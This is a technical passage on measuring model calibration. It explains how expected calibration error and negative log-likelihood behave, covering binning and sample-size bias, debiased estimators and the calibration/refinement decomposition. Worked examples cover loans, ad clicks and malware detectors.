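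The choice between pooled and class-wise measures can determine whether recalibration appears to work. On ImageNet, Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning, which replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin. It cut the ordinary ECE by 78%, from 0.067 to 0.015, but cut a class-wise ECE by only 19%, from 0.224 to 0.181. Histogram binning done separately for each class cut the class-wise ECE further, to 0.156, but raised the ordinary ECE from its original 0.067 to 0.083. The class-wise figures are probably quite noisy, since splitting the data among 1,000 classes leaves few photographs per bin. Nixon and colleagues also ranked ten models per data set with many variants of ECE. The average rank correlation between the variants, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.43 to 0.62 on one set of small photographs and 0.11 to 0.35 on handwritten digits.

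### Errors that cancel

Averaging within a bin lets errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a frozen model gives 800 borrowers a default probability of 0.01 and 200 borrowers a probability of 0.09, and the true rates in the test year are 0.02 and 0.05. The predictions imply 8 + 18 = 26 defaults, and 16 + 10 = 26 occur. With equal-width bins of 0.1, all 1,000 borrowers are in the same bin and the ECE is zero, even though the predicted risk is half the true risk in the larger group and almost twice in the smaller one. Five equal-count bins would separate the groups and give the correct average error, 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.016.

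Kumar and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling noise, binning can only lower the measured calibration error. They also show that for any set of bins there are data on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. This requires a calibration curve that swings up and down inside each bin. Roelofs and colleagues argue that normally trained models should have rising curves, in which case errors that cancel within a bin cannot lower the measured error by much more than the bin's width. But a bin width of 0.1 is five times the frequency of an event that occurs 2% of the time.

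Such swings also limit how well any method can estimate ECE from data. If the scores are continuous, few cases share a score, so a finite sample is not enough to determine how the true frequency varies between neighbouring scores. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that no procedure can reliably estimate the true ECE in general without further assumptions. Any ECE computed in practice therefore measures calibration error at a chosen resolution.

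When one class dominates, ECE can hide large errors on the others because they contribute little to the average. Suppose a fraud system labels 95% of transactions as ordinary with well-calibrated confidence, and labels the other 5% as fraud with a confidence of 0.80 when only 40% of them are fraud. The top-class ECE is 0.05 × 0.40, or 0.02, which looks good even though 60% of the fraud warnings are false. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*, added imbalance-aware versions of three standard measures when they tested Android malware detectors on data that changed over time. A simpler precaution is to report the gap between confidence and accuracy separately for cases above the decision threshold, which would reveal the 0.40 gap in this example.

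### Why small samples look miscalibrated

Sampling noise tends to raise expected calibration error, whereas cancellation lowers it. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the observed frequency in a bin will differ somewhat from the prediction by chance. Because the metric takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, these differences add up across bins instead of averaging out.

The size of this bias follows from the binomial distribution. In a bin with $m$ cases and a true rate $p$, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. The average absolute deviation of a normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. With $B$ equal-count bins, $m$ is $n/B$, so a perfectly calibrated model with rates near $p$ has an average ECE of about

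$$0.80\,\sqrt{\frac{B\,p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For ten bins and rates near 0.2:

| Cases | Cases per bin | Average ECE of a perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.032 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0.014 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 0.007 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.003 |

Even if a model is perfectly calibrated in both years, its expected calibration error will appear ten times worse in a year with 1,000 cases than in a year with 100,000. The most recent year often has the fewest complete outcomes because labels arrive late, so this bias can easily look like a decline in calibration over time.

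Subtracting the table's figure from every ECE would overcorrect, because the bias is smaller when predictions are truly miscalibrated. If every prediction is 0.05 too high and each bin has 100 cases, chance seldom reverses the sign of a bin's gap, so positive and negative deviations mostly cancel. The average ECE is then 0.054, only 0.004 above the true value. Subtracting the table's 0.032 would leave 0.022, less than half the true error.

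Roelofs and colleagues measured this bias by simulating outcomes from known calibration curves, using realistic distributions of scores from image classifiers. They found it to be worst for perfectly calibrated models, and smaller with equal-count bins than with equal-width ones. In a further simulation, detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500 cases the error had to exceed 10% for reliable detection. The bias can also affect the choice of a remedy. For ten image classifiers, the standard ECE picked the best of three recalibration methods only three times, while a less biased estimate picked it seven times. ("Best" here relied on fitted curves, since nobody knows the true error of a real network.)

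If the bins get narrower as data are added, the bias disappears only if the number of cases per bin also grows. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that the measure otherwise reaches a "noise floor" above zero. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias of the squared version becomes negligible if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases.

Noise can also give a vague model a lower ECE than the true probabilities. In the table's first row, the true probabilities have an average ECE of 0.032. A model that predicts the average rate of 0.2 for all 1,000 cases puts them in a single bin and scores about 0.010. With unlimited data, this constant prediction would score zero, as Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) found that all known calibration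 measures could give dishonest predictions better scores than honest ones on finite samples. It introduces one that does not, the averaged two-bin calibration error, and shows that a version of squared ECE with equal-count bins can also be made truthful.

### Repairs and their limits

Nixon and colleagues' *adaptive calibration error* uses equal-count bins for each class separately and averages all the gaps, which addresses sparse bins and includes the classes that the top-class form ignores. Rankings of recalibration methods changed much less with the number of bins than they did under equal-width measures. But the measure still averages absolute gaps, so noise adds up instead of cancelling, and the bias grows when the cases are spread over many bins.

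The debiased estimate corrects the noise itself. It works on squared gaps, because the expected square of the noise is simply its variance, which can be subtracted:

$$\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\left[(\bar y_b-\bar p_b)^2-\frac{\bar y_b(1-\bar y_b)}{n_b-1}\right].$$

Suppose a bin has 100 cases, a mean prediction of 0.20 and an observed frequency of 0.24. The squared gap is 0.0016 and the correction is 0.0018. Subtracting the correction makes the bin's contribution slightly negative, as it should be for a gap no larger than chance would produce. Kumar and colleagues took the formula from meteorology. They proved that the number of cases needed grows with the square root of the number of bins for the corrected estimate, and in proportion to the number of bins for the uncorrected one.

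For the ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, they offer only a heuristic correction. It redraws each bin's frequency from a normal distribution around the observed one, computes the average ECE of these redraws, and subtracts the increase from the original score. This helped in their experiments, but it does not make scores comparable between years with different numbers of cases. If a model is perfectly calibrated, the observed gaps already contain noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the redraws add independent noise of the same size. The average absolute gap rises from 0.80$\sigma$ to 0.80$\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so subtracting the increase removes only about 41% of the bias. With 1,000 cases and ten bins, the correction lowers such a model's average ECE from 0.032 to 0.019, still ten times the corrected figure for 100,000 cases.

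Roelofs and colleagues propose ECE-sweep, which keeps adding equal-count bins as long as the observed frequencies rise from each bin to the next. On realistic simulated data, its average absolute bias was about 30% lower than that of the debiased estimate, although the debiased estimate did better for perfectly calibrated models. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep for all its calibration measurements on language models. ECE-sweep is riskier in a test on later years because it treats any fall in observed frequency between bins as noise, and Roelofs and colleagues assume that shifts between data splits are negligible. If concept shift has put two groups in the wrong order, the sweep may stop at a few wide bins, in which the errors cancel.

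Smooth ECE addresses ECE's sensitivity to small changes in the predictions. In an example from Rossellini and colleagues, an event happens in 75% of cases, and a model that predicts 0.75 for every case is perfectly calibrated. If the prediction drops by 0.001 for the cases that will have the event and rises by 0.001 for the others, the exact ECE jumps from 0 to 0.376, because every case scored 0.749 has the event and no case scored 0.751 does. Binned ECE can jump in a similar way when predictions cross the edge of a bin.

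Błasiok and Nakkiran replace the bins with a weighted average at each point $t$ of the scale, in which cases with predictions near $t$ count most:

$$\int_0^1\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_\sigma(t,p_i)\,(y_i-p_i)\right|dt,$$

where $K_\sigma$ is a bell-shaped weight of width $\sigma$, adjusted at 0 and 1. The user does not choose the width: as Lane explains, a search finds the value of $\sigma$ that equals the resulting score. On one data set this gave 0.138, while binned ECE with 15 bins gave 0.161. Smooth ECE still takes the absolute value of noisy averages, so a small sample of a perfectly calibrated model will still score above zero. Smoothing can also blur differences. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024), smooth ECE plots revealed the problems of one recalibration method but made it harder to compare two others.

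Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues measure calibration without bins or smoothing. They sort the cases by prediction, keep a running total of outcome minus prediction from the lowest score to the highest, and divide it by $n$. The measure is the range of this total. In the example of the 1,000 borrowers, the total rises to 0.008 over the low-risk group and returns to zero over the high-risk group, so the range is 0.008, while equal-width ECE is zero. For a perfectly calibrated model with rates near 0.2, the range also falls with sample size, from about 0.020 on 1,000 cases to 0.002 on 100,000. Its distribution for such a model is known, however, which makes it convenient for testing calibration.

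Rossellini and colleagues connect decisions to *cutoff calibration error*, a quantity closely related to ECE that measures the largest total error over any interval of predictions. Suppose someone acts whenever the prediction exceeds a threshold, and the losses from the two possible errors add up to 1. Their average loss is then at most twice the cutoff error above what it would be with the best order-preserving correction of the predictions. Ordinary ECE gives a stronger guarantee that also covers corrections that reorder the predictions, but it cannot be reliably estimated. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) introduces a measure with a guarantee for any decision-maker and nearly the best possible accuracy from small samples.

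*V-ECE* (2026) estimates ordinary calibration error through a fitted recalibration map. For absolute gaps, the map only has to indicate whether each prediction is too high or too low. It tends to get this direction wrong where the gap is small, so these mistakes have little effect on the estimate. If the map is fitted on separate cases, noise in the test outcomes is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it, which avoids the main cause of the upward bias.

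### Comparing two years

A comparison of two years can combine these methods as follows.

1. Before looking at the results, choose the event and use its probability, not the top class's. With several classes, do this for each class that matters. Use the same number of equal-count bins in both years, few enough to leave at least about 100 cases per bin in the smaller year.
2. Draw both reliability diagrams with the number of cases per bin, and compare each year's average prediction with its event rate.
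3. Compute each year's ECE and a simulated baseline. For the baseline, keep the year's actual predictions, draw an artificial outcome for each case with exactly the predicted probability, compute the ECE, and repeat this 1,000 times. An ECE below the 95th percentile of these values is no evidence of miscalibration, though it does not prove good calibration either.
4. Draw many random samples from the larger year, each as large as the smaller year, and average their ECEs. This gives both years a similar amount of noise. Friesacher and colleagues avoided much of the problem by dividing each assay's history into periods with roughly equal numbers of measurements.
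5. Compute the debiased squared error for both years, and a confidence interval for the difference.

The bootstrap gives a confidence interval by resampling the cases with replacement and recomputing ECE each time. Different years contain different cases, so each year needs its own resampling, but two models tested on the same year should share resampled cases. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) uses 1,000 paired resamples for smooth ECE and also checks its results with equal-width and equal-count bins. If cases come in groups, such as several visits by one patient, the resampling should draw whole groups. Afrin and Shihab resample both the language models they test and the subject areas of the questions.

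Resampling adds more noise, so the bootstrap values of any of these errors tend to lie above the original estimate. *Calibration without Ground Truth* notes that its intervals need not contain the estimate. A reasonable approximation is to centre the interval on the debiased difference and take only its width from the bootstrap. For models close to perfect calibration, the estimate follows a different distribution, and *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives intervals for the squared error that use separate variances for calibrated and miscalibrated models. With very small tests, ECE is hardly worth comparing. Afrin and Shihab had 24 cases per test, used four bins, and interpret ECE only in aggregate. In a test of that size, noise alone gives an ECE of about 0.16 if half of the outcomes are positive.

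Suppose a frozen model has an ECE of 0.012 on 100,000 loans from 2016 and 0.036 on the 1,000 loans from 2018 whose outcomes are complete, with ten equal-count bins and default rates near 0.2. Most of this increase can be explained by the smaller sample. In simulations of a perfectly calibrated model, ECE averages 0.003 at the 2016 sample size and 0.032 at the 2018 size, with 95th percentiles of about 0.0045 and 0.045. The 2016 ECE is therefore clear evidence of a small calibration error, while the 2018 ECE is within the range of chance. Random samples of 1,000 loans from 2016 have an average ECE of about 0.033, nearly the same as in 2018. These data give no sign that calibration became worse, but 1,000 loans are too few to rule out a moderate decline.

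## What negative log-likelihood measures

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) scores each case separately, so unlike ECE it needs no bins. It gets worse when the probabilities are miscalibrated or fail to separate likely cases from unlikely ones.

### The formula

For $n$ cases with predicted event probabilities $p_i$ and outcomes $y_i$ (1 if the event happened and 0 if not),

$$\text{NLL}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right].$$

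One of the two terms in the bracket is always zero, so each case costs minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. The same rule covers any number of classes:

$$\text{NLL}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_{i,y_i},$$

where $p_{i,y_i}$ is the probability given to the class that occurred. A network that gives 0.67 to frog, 0.24 to cat and 0.09 to human has a cost of 0.40 if the picture shows a frog and 2.41 if it shows a human. How it divides the remaining probability among the other classes makes no difference.

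When an outcome occurs, its negative log-likelihood is 0.11 if its predicted probability was 90%, and 0.69 if it was 50%. For predicted probabilities of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the values are 2.30, 4.61 and 6.91. Each further tenfold drop in probability adds another 2.30, without limit.

The *likelihood* is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to the outcomes that occurred. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and NLL is the negative of that sum averaged over the examples, so $e^{-\text{NLL}}$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities. For example, an NLL of 0.426 corresponds to a geometric mean of 0.65. Most neural networks are trained to minimize the same quantity, which is called cross-entropy in that setting.

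### Why the true probability has the lowest expected cost

Suppose an event has a true probability $q$ and a model states $p$. The expected cost and its derivative are

$$L(p)=-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p),\qquad L'(p)=\frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}.$$

The denominator is positive, so the expected loss falls as $p$ rises towards $q$ and increases once $p$ exceeds $q$. Its only minimum is at $p=q$. If the true probability is 0.3, the expected loss is 0.611 for a stated probability of 0.3, 0.639 for 0.2, 0.693 for 0.5 and 1.39 for 0.01.

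A *proper scoring rule* is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probabilities. NLL is *strictly* proper, because stating any other probabilities gives a worse expected score. The absolute difference between the outcome and the stated probability is not a proper score. Under that rule, a forecaster who believed in a 30% chance would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 30% and only 0.30 for stating zero. ECE is not proper either, as Ovadia and colleagues note.

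Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, connect NLL with decisions. Suppose people act whenever $p$ exceeds a threshold $a$, a missed event costs $1/a$ and a false alarm costs $1/(1-a)$. These costs make $a$ the best threshold, and at 10% a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, as in the use of ADNEX. If the event happens, the model causes a miss at every threshold above $p$. Adding up those costs gives

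$$\int_p^1\frac{da}{a}=-\ln p,$$

which is the NLL of the case. The same sum over false alarms gives $-\ln(1-p)$ when the event does not happen. NLL is therefore the cost of decisions summed over all thresholds, and a model with a low NLL can still do badly at the one threshold a hospital uses.

### Calibration and refinement

Even a forecaster who states the true probability has an expected cost, the *entropy* $H(q)=-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)$. It is zero for a certain outcome and reaches its maximum of 0.693 at $q=0.5$. Stating $p$ instead raises the expected cost by

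$$D(q\,\|\,p)=L(p)-L(q)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

This extra loss is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. It is zero when $p=q$ and positive otherwise, but it isn't symmetric. Predicting 0.01 when the truth is 0.10 adds 0.144 to the expected loss, while predicting 0.10 when the truth is 0.01 adds 0.071. An error of the same size in the middle of the scale, predicting 0.59 when the truth is 0.50, adds only 0.016.

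The two quantities split a model's NLL. Take all the cases with the same prediction $p$, and let $c$ be the true event frequency among them. Their average cost is $-c\ln p-(1-c)\ln(1-p)$, which equals $D(c\,\|\,p)+H(c)$. Averaging over all predictions gives

$$\text{expected NLL}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[D(c\,\|\,p)\right]}_{\text{calibration}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[H(c)\right]}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

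The calibration term is the extra loss from predicting $p$ when the event occurs with frequency $c$. The refinement term is the loss that would remain if every $p$ equaled $c$. It is low when the predictions sort cases into groups where the event almost always or almost never occurs. Lower is better for both terms.

The table applies this to the 100 cases used earlier to calculate ECE, treating the observed frequencies as the true ones.

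| Cases | Prediction | Frequency | Average cost | Calibration | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.237 | 0.010 | 0.227 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.526 | 0.026 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.738 | 0.050 | 0.688 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.545 | 0.044 | 0.500 |
| All 100 | | | 0.426 | 0.025 | 0.401 |

Miscalibration accounts for only 6% of this model's NLL, even though it overestimates the risk at every level.

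Refinement depends partly on the model and partly on how uncertain the outcome is to begin with. Let $\bar c$ be the overall event rate. A forecaster who gives everyone $\bar c$ has an expected cost of $H(\bar c)$. This forecaster's extra cost in a group with frequency $c$ is $D(c\,\|\,\bar c)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[H(c)\right]=H(\bar c)-\mathbb{E}\left[D(c\,\|\,\bar c)\right].$$

The subtracted term, called *resolution*, measures how much information the predictions give about the outcome. In the example, the event rate is 0.26, which gives an entropy of 0.573. The resolution is 0.172, so the NLL is 0.573 − 0.172 + 0.025 = 0.426. DeGroot and Fienberg derived the split into calibration and refinement for two outcomes in 1983. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the decomposition to any number of classes and any strictly proper score.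 Weather researchers had long used the decomposition for one such score, the Brier score, but Bröcker found that few seemed to know the general result.

NLL can also be compared with the entropy of the class frequencies. Ferrer and Ramos divide NLL by this entropy, which gives 0.74 here. A ratio above 1 means that the model does worse than predicting the overall rate for everyone. A well-calibrated model cannot do that, so recalibration can fix the problem. The entropy changes with the event rate, which complicates comparisons between years.

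### What recalibration can recover

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) divides refinement differently, into information the model lost when it reduced the inputs to a score and uncertainty that remains even with all the inputs. In the paper's example, half of the cases have a true risk of 0.9 and half have 0.1, but the model gives everyone 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated and has an NLL of 0.693, of which 0.325 is unavoidable with these inputs and 0.368 comes from lost information.

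The same arithmetic applies to concept shift. In the earlier example, two equally large groups had a score of 0.30, and a new drug halved the risk in one of them to 0.15. The frozen model's NLL is then 0.031 above the lowest value achievable from the inputs. Recalibrating the score to 0.225 removes 0.014, the calibration term. The other 0.016 (the figures are rounded) remains because both groups still share a score.

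Recalibration cannot reduce the refinement term. *Calibeating* (2022) points out that, in a binned version of the decomposition, this term depends only on which cases share a bin, whatever number the forecaster assigns to that bin. A strictly increasing map keeps different scores different, so it leaves the term unchanged. A map that merges scores, such as a step function, can increase it.

### Estimating the two terms

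NLL is easy to compute, but its two parts depend on the frequency $c$ for each score, which is unknown. If every case has its own score, the observed frequency at each score is 0 or 1. The estimated refinement is then zero, so all of the NLL appears to be miscalibration. Ferrer and Ramos call this decomposition meaningless because no model would separate new cases perfectly.

Binning reduces the problem, but the calibration term is still biased upward. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the term averages about $B/(2n)$ by chance, where $B$ is the number of bins and $n$ the number of cases. With four bins and 100 cases this is 0.02, so the 0.025 in the table would not be evidence of miscalibration in a real test.

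A better way to estimate the calibration term is to fit a recalibration map and record how much the NLL falls. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that this term equals the expected NLL minus the lowest expected NLL that any map of the predictions can reach. A map can assign any number to a group of cases with the same score. Because NLL is proper, the best number is the group's true probability of the positive class, $c$, which leaves an expected NLL equal to the entropy $H(c)$.

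Ferrer and Ramos call the drop the *calibration loss* and recommend fitting the map on cases outside the test set. In a test on a later year, an analyst could fit the map on half of that year's cases, score the other half before and after applying the map, and then swap the halves. This procedure uses labels from the test year, so it is only a diagnosis.

The result depends on the kind of map, because a flexible one can fit noise and a rigid one can miss real errors. In the table, the true odds are about half the predicted odds. Subtracting ln 2 from every log-odds lowers the NLL by 0.024, nearly the whole calibration term. *Temperature scaling*, which divides all logits by one fitted number, would lower it by only about 0.0003, because it cannot move all the predictions in the same direction. Berta and colleagues mostly use temperature scaling for their estimates, but note that unbalanced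 classes also require an intercept. An estimate for later years also needs an intercept, since a change in the event rate is among the most likely sources of error.

### Confident errors, clipping and class balance

Because the loss on a single case has no upper limit, a few confident errors can account for most of a test set's NLL. Suppose a model gives 0.99 to the actual outcome in 995 cases and 0.0001 in the other five. The 995 cases add 10 to the total NLL and the five add 46, so 0.5% of the cases account for 82% of the total. A sample with two such errors, or eight, would give a very different result.

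The malware detectors tested by Li and colleagues show how large this effect can be. One network was right on 99.28% of test apps from the same source as its training data, with an NLL of 0.100. If its errors account for nearly all of that, their average NLL was about 14, which corresponds to a probability of about one in a million for the correct class. Temperature scaling cut the network's NLL to 0.052 without changing any of its decisions. On apps from another collection, accuracy fell to 64% and the NLL rose to 5.52, or 1.65 with temperature scaling. Both values are worse than the 0.69 that would result from giving every app a probability of 0.5.

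The NLL is infinite if a model assigns zero probability to even one outcome that occurs. Software often prevents this by *clipping*, which replaces probabilities below a small number $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon$, and those above $1-\varepsilon$ with $1-\varepsilon$. One such error then adds 34.5 to the total loss if $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-15}$, but 6.9 if it is 0.001. In a test of 1,000 cases, that raises the mean NLL by 0.035 or 0.007. A fair comparison requires choosing $\varepsilon$ before the test, using it for every model and reporting how many cases it affected.

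Some zeros are rounding errors. A logit of 40 gives a probability that a computer rounds to exactly 1. If the event does not happen, the correct negative log-likelihood is 40, and software that computes it directly from the logits returns this value. Other zeros come from recalibration methods such as isotonic regression. Berta and colleagues avoid them by mixing the recalibrated probabilities with equal probabilities for all classes, which get a weight of $1/(N+1)$ after calibration on $N$ cases. With two classes and 1,000 calibration cases, a zero becomes about 0.0005. Unlike clipping during the test, this changes the forecasts that people receive.

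When one class is rare, Li and colleagues also compute a *class-balanced NLL*, which averages the loss within each class and then gives the classes equal weight. For the same network on familiar apps, it was 0.329, compared with an ordinary NLL of 0.100. About 12% of the apps were malicious, so the average loss must have been about 0.03 for harmless apps and 0.63 for malicious ones.

The balanced version is useful for finding such a difference, but it is a poor measure of calibration. Suppose 10% of cases have the event. Equal class weights make each event count nine times as much as each non-event, so for a case with a true probability of 0.10, the prediction with the best expected score is 0.50. The score is proper only for a population in which both classes are equally common. It also doesn't detect the loss of calibration from pure label shift. The distribution of scores within each class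 doesn't change, so a frozen model's balanced NLL stays the same however much the event rate changes. Ferrer and Ramos describe a more flexible version, whose weights reflect the class frequencies the analyst expects in use.

The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, is also strictly proper, but it cannot exceed 1 for a single event. An event given a probability of 10%, 1% or 0.1% scores 0.81, 0.98 or 0.998 when it happens, so a forecast of 0.1% is penalized barely more than one of 1%. On the malware from another collection, temperature scaling cut the network's NLL by 70% but its Brier score only from 0.35 to 0.31. The Brier score's calibration term is the average squared gap between prediction and frequency, as in the squared version of ECE. Ordinary ECE uses absolute gaps, which Ferrer and Ramos show do not come from any proper scoring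 rule. The Brier score also gives little weight to decision thresholds near 0 and 1. Ferrer and Ramos therefore prefer NLL for high-stakes uses that depend on very low or very high probabilities, while Ovadia and colleagues warn that NLL can overemphasize such probabilities.

### Why accuracy can improve while NLL gets worse

Developers usually train a network for many passes over the same data, and often keep the version with the lowest NLL on separate validation data. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) tracked a 110-layer network as it trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27%, but its test NLL rose.

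In their explanation, a network that already classifies nearly all training cases correctly can still lower its training NLL by becoming more confident. On new cases, the extra confidence lowers NLL slightly when the network is right and raises it a lot when it is wrong. Suppose a network is right on 71% of new cases, giving the true class a probability of 0.8 when right and 0.1 when wrong. Its NLL is 0.83. After more training, it is right on 73% of new cases but gives the true class 0.98 when right and 0.01 when wrong, so its NLL rises to 1.26.

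The refinement part of NLL may still be improving while the calibration part gets worse. Berta and colleagues tracked both while training an image classifier and found that they reached their minimums at different times, so the version with the lowest total NLL was best on neither. They left out a common safeguard against overfitting in this run to make the effect easier to see. They propose choosing the version with the lowest validation NLL *after* temperature scaling, and then recalibrating it.

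On CIFAR-100, this lowered the final test NLL from 1.015 to 0.983 for one network and from 0.798 to 0.771 for a larger one. Both methods ended with temperature scaling, so the gain of about 3% came from the choice of version. Accuracy hardly changed, and there was almost no gain on a set of photographed house numbers. Across 196 tabular data sets, the advantage became clear only above about 10,000 cases. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) reports a similar pattern on photographs with unreliable labels. Choosing by the loss after post-processing selected a version from the 30th pass over the data instead of the 10th. The later version had a higher raw loss (1.189 against 1.040) but a lower final loss (0.888 against 0.931). That post-processing also reduced the error rate, so recalibration cannot explain the whole gain.

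Whether calibration error or refinement error reaches its minimum first depends on the data. Berta and colleagues analysed logistic regression with varying penalties on large coefficients. When most inputs were about equally informative, calibration error was lowest at a stronger penalty than refinement error, which corresponds to stopping training earlier. Their image classifiers behaved the same way. When only a few inputs were informative, refinement error could reach its minimum first. Large models that see their training data only once are often well calibrated, but fine-tuning them with repeated passes can make them poorly calibrated.

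None of these experiments tested the models on later years. A version chosen for its refinement may be very overconfident before recalibration, so the method suits organisations that will recalibrate the model before using it. For those that will use the raw probabilities, choosing by ordinary validation NLL is safer.

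## Why the two measures can prefer different models

ECE measures only calibration, whereas NLL measures both calibration and refinement, and a single case can raise NLL without limit. One model can therefore have the lower ECE and another the lower NLL on the same test year.

### Three models in one test year

In a hypothetical test year with 1,000 cases, the true event rate is 0.05 for 800 cases and 0.80 for the other 200. With no sampling noise, the observed frequencies equal these rates, so 40 + 160 = 200 events occur. Model A predicts the overall rate, 0.20, for every case. Model B predicts 0.10 for the low-risk group and 0.90 for the high-risk group. Model C predicts each group's true rate.

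| Model | Predictions | ECE | NLL | Refinement | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 for all | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| B | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.060 | 0.281 | 0.259 | 0.022 |
| C | 0.05 and 0.80 | 0 | 0.259 | 0.259 | 0 |

B's ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. Its average NLL is 0.215 in the low-risk group and 0.545 in the high-risk group, or 0.281 overall. Predicting the true rates would give 0.199 and 0.500, or 0.259 overall. The refinement term of B's NLL is therefore 0.259, and the remaining 0.022 is the calibration term.

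Model A ties with C and beats B on ECE. On NLL, A is much worse than B and C because it gives both groups the same probability, which provides no information about who is at risk. A recalibration map that sends 0.10 to 0.05 and 0.90 to 0.80 would turn B into C, but no map can separate the two groups for A.

A few very bad predictions can also raise NLL substantially while barely changing ECE. Suppose C gives a probability of one in a million to five of the 40 low-risk cases that have the event, and is otherwise unchanged. The loss on each of these cases rises from 3.0 to 13.8, which raises C's NLL to 0.313, well above B's. With ten equal-width bins, the five cases share a bin with the other 795 low-risk cases, so the bin's average prediction drops only from 0.0500 to 0.0497, and C's ECE is 0.00025. Even if the analyst groups cases by their exact prediction, ECE is only 0.010, because the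 five cases are 0.5% of the total and no gap can exceed 1.

Clipping the predicted probabilities can change the ranking again. A limit of 0.001 would lower C's NLL from 0.313 to 0.278, slightly below B's, but the limit of one in a million that Afrin and Shihab set before their tests would leave it unchanged.

### Why small calibration gaps barely affect NLL

ECE grows in proportion to the gap between prediction and frequency, but NLL's calibration term grows roughly with the square of the gap. If the true frequency is $c$ and the prediction $p$ is close to it,

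$$D(c\,\|\,p)\approx\frac{(p-c)^2}{2c(1-c)}.$$

At a frequency of 0.17, a gap of 0.01 in every prediction adds 0.01 to ECE but only about 0.00035 to NLL. When all the candidate models are fairly well calibrated, their NLLs therefore differ mostly because of refinement.

In the advertising data that Liu analysed, where the click rate was about 17%, recalibration cut ECE by as much as 61% in some cases and more than doubled it in another, but it never changed log loss (average negative log-likelihood) by more than 0.0009. The two measures moved in opposite directions in 9 of 48 cases.

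The two measures also favored different models on some days. On 29 October, logistic regression trained on data up to 26 October had an ECE of 0.0072 and a log loss of 0.3858. DeepFM, a neural network trained on the same days, had a worse ECE (0.0116) but a better log loss (0.3825). It also ranked the cases better, with an AUC of 0.744 against 0.737. But the networks' ECE varied a lot when Liu repeated the training with other random seeds, so a disagreement this small may come from the choice of seed rather than from a consistent difference between the two kinds of model.

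### When the event becomes rarer

Comparing one model's NLL between years can also be misleading. Suppose model A keeps predicting 0.20 for everyone when the event rate falls from 20% to 10%. Its ECE rises from 0 to 0.10, but its NLL improves from 0.500 to 0.362. Each event has a loss of 1.61 and each non-event a loss of 0.22, and the new year has fewer events. The forecast got worse, but the year was easier to predict. A constant forecast of 0.10 would have scored 0.325.

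The same effect occurs with a more useful model. If pure label shift halves the event rate to 10%, model C without the five bad predictions assigns a probability of 0.05 to 875 cases, 20 of which have the event, and 0.80 to 125 cases, 80 of which have it. Its NLL falls from 0.259 to 0.194, while its ECE rises from 0 to 0.044.

Dividing each NLL by the NLL of the year's base-rate forecast, which always predicts that year's event rate, reveals the decline, as the ratio rises from 0.52 to 0.60. About a third of this increase is not due to miscalibration, because even with ideal recalibration C would have an NLL of 0.177 and a ratio of 0.54 in the second year. The calibration term, which rises from 0 to 0.017, is a more direct way to track one model over time. Models are easiest to compare within a single year, since they then face the same cases and the same base rate.

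In Liu's data, the log loss of a logistic regression improved by almost 10% from 27 to 28 October, from 0.4122 to 0.3726, while its ECE rose slightly from 0.0097 to 0.0101. The click rate had fallen from 18.0% to 15.2%. When the model's log loss is divided by that of a forecast that always predicts the day's click rate, the two days are almost the same, with ratios of 0.873 and 0.874. Liu also found that much of the apparent advantage of later test days over a random split disappeared after this adjustment.

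### Android malware, 2014 to 2016

An older study found a much larger disagreement, although not in its test on later years. Li and colleagues built 24 Android malware detectors by combining four neural networks with six ways of producing probabilities. The four networks differ mainly in what they read:

- **DeepDrebin** uses a list of features from the app's manifest and code, such as the permissions it requests.
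- **MultimodalNN** combines five kinds of features, each with its own sub-network.
- **DeepDroid** reads the sequence of instructions in the code.
- **Droidetec** reads the sequence of function calls.

The six versions of each network were the unmodified one, one with temperature scaling, two approximate Bayesian methods and two kinds of ensemble.

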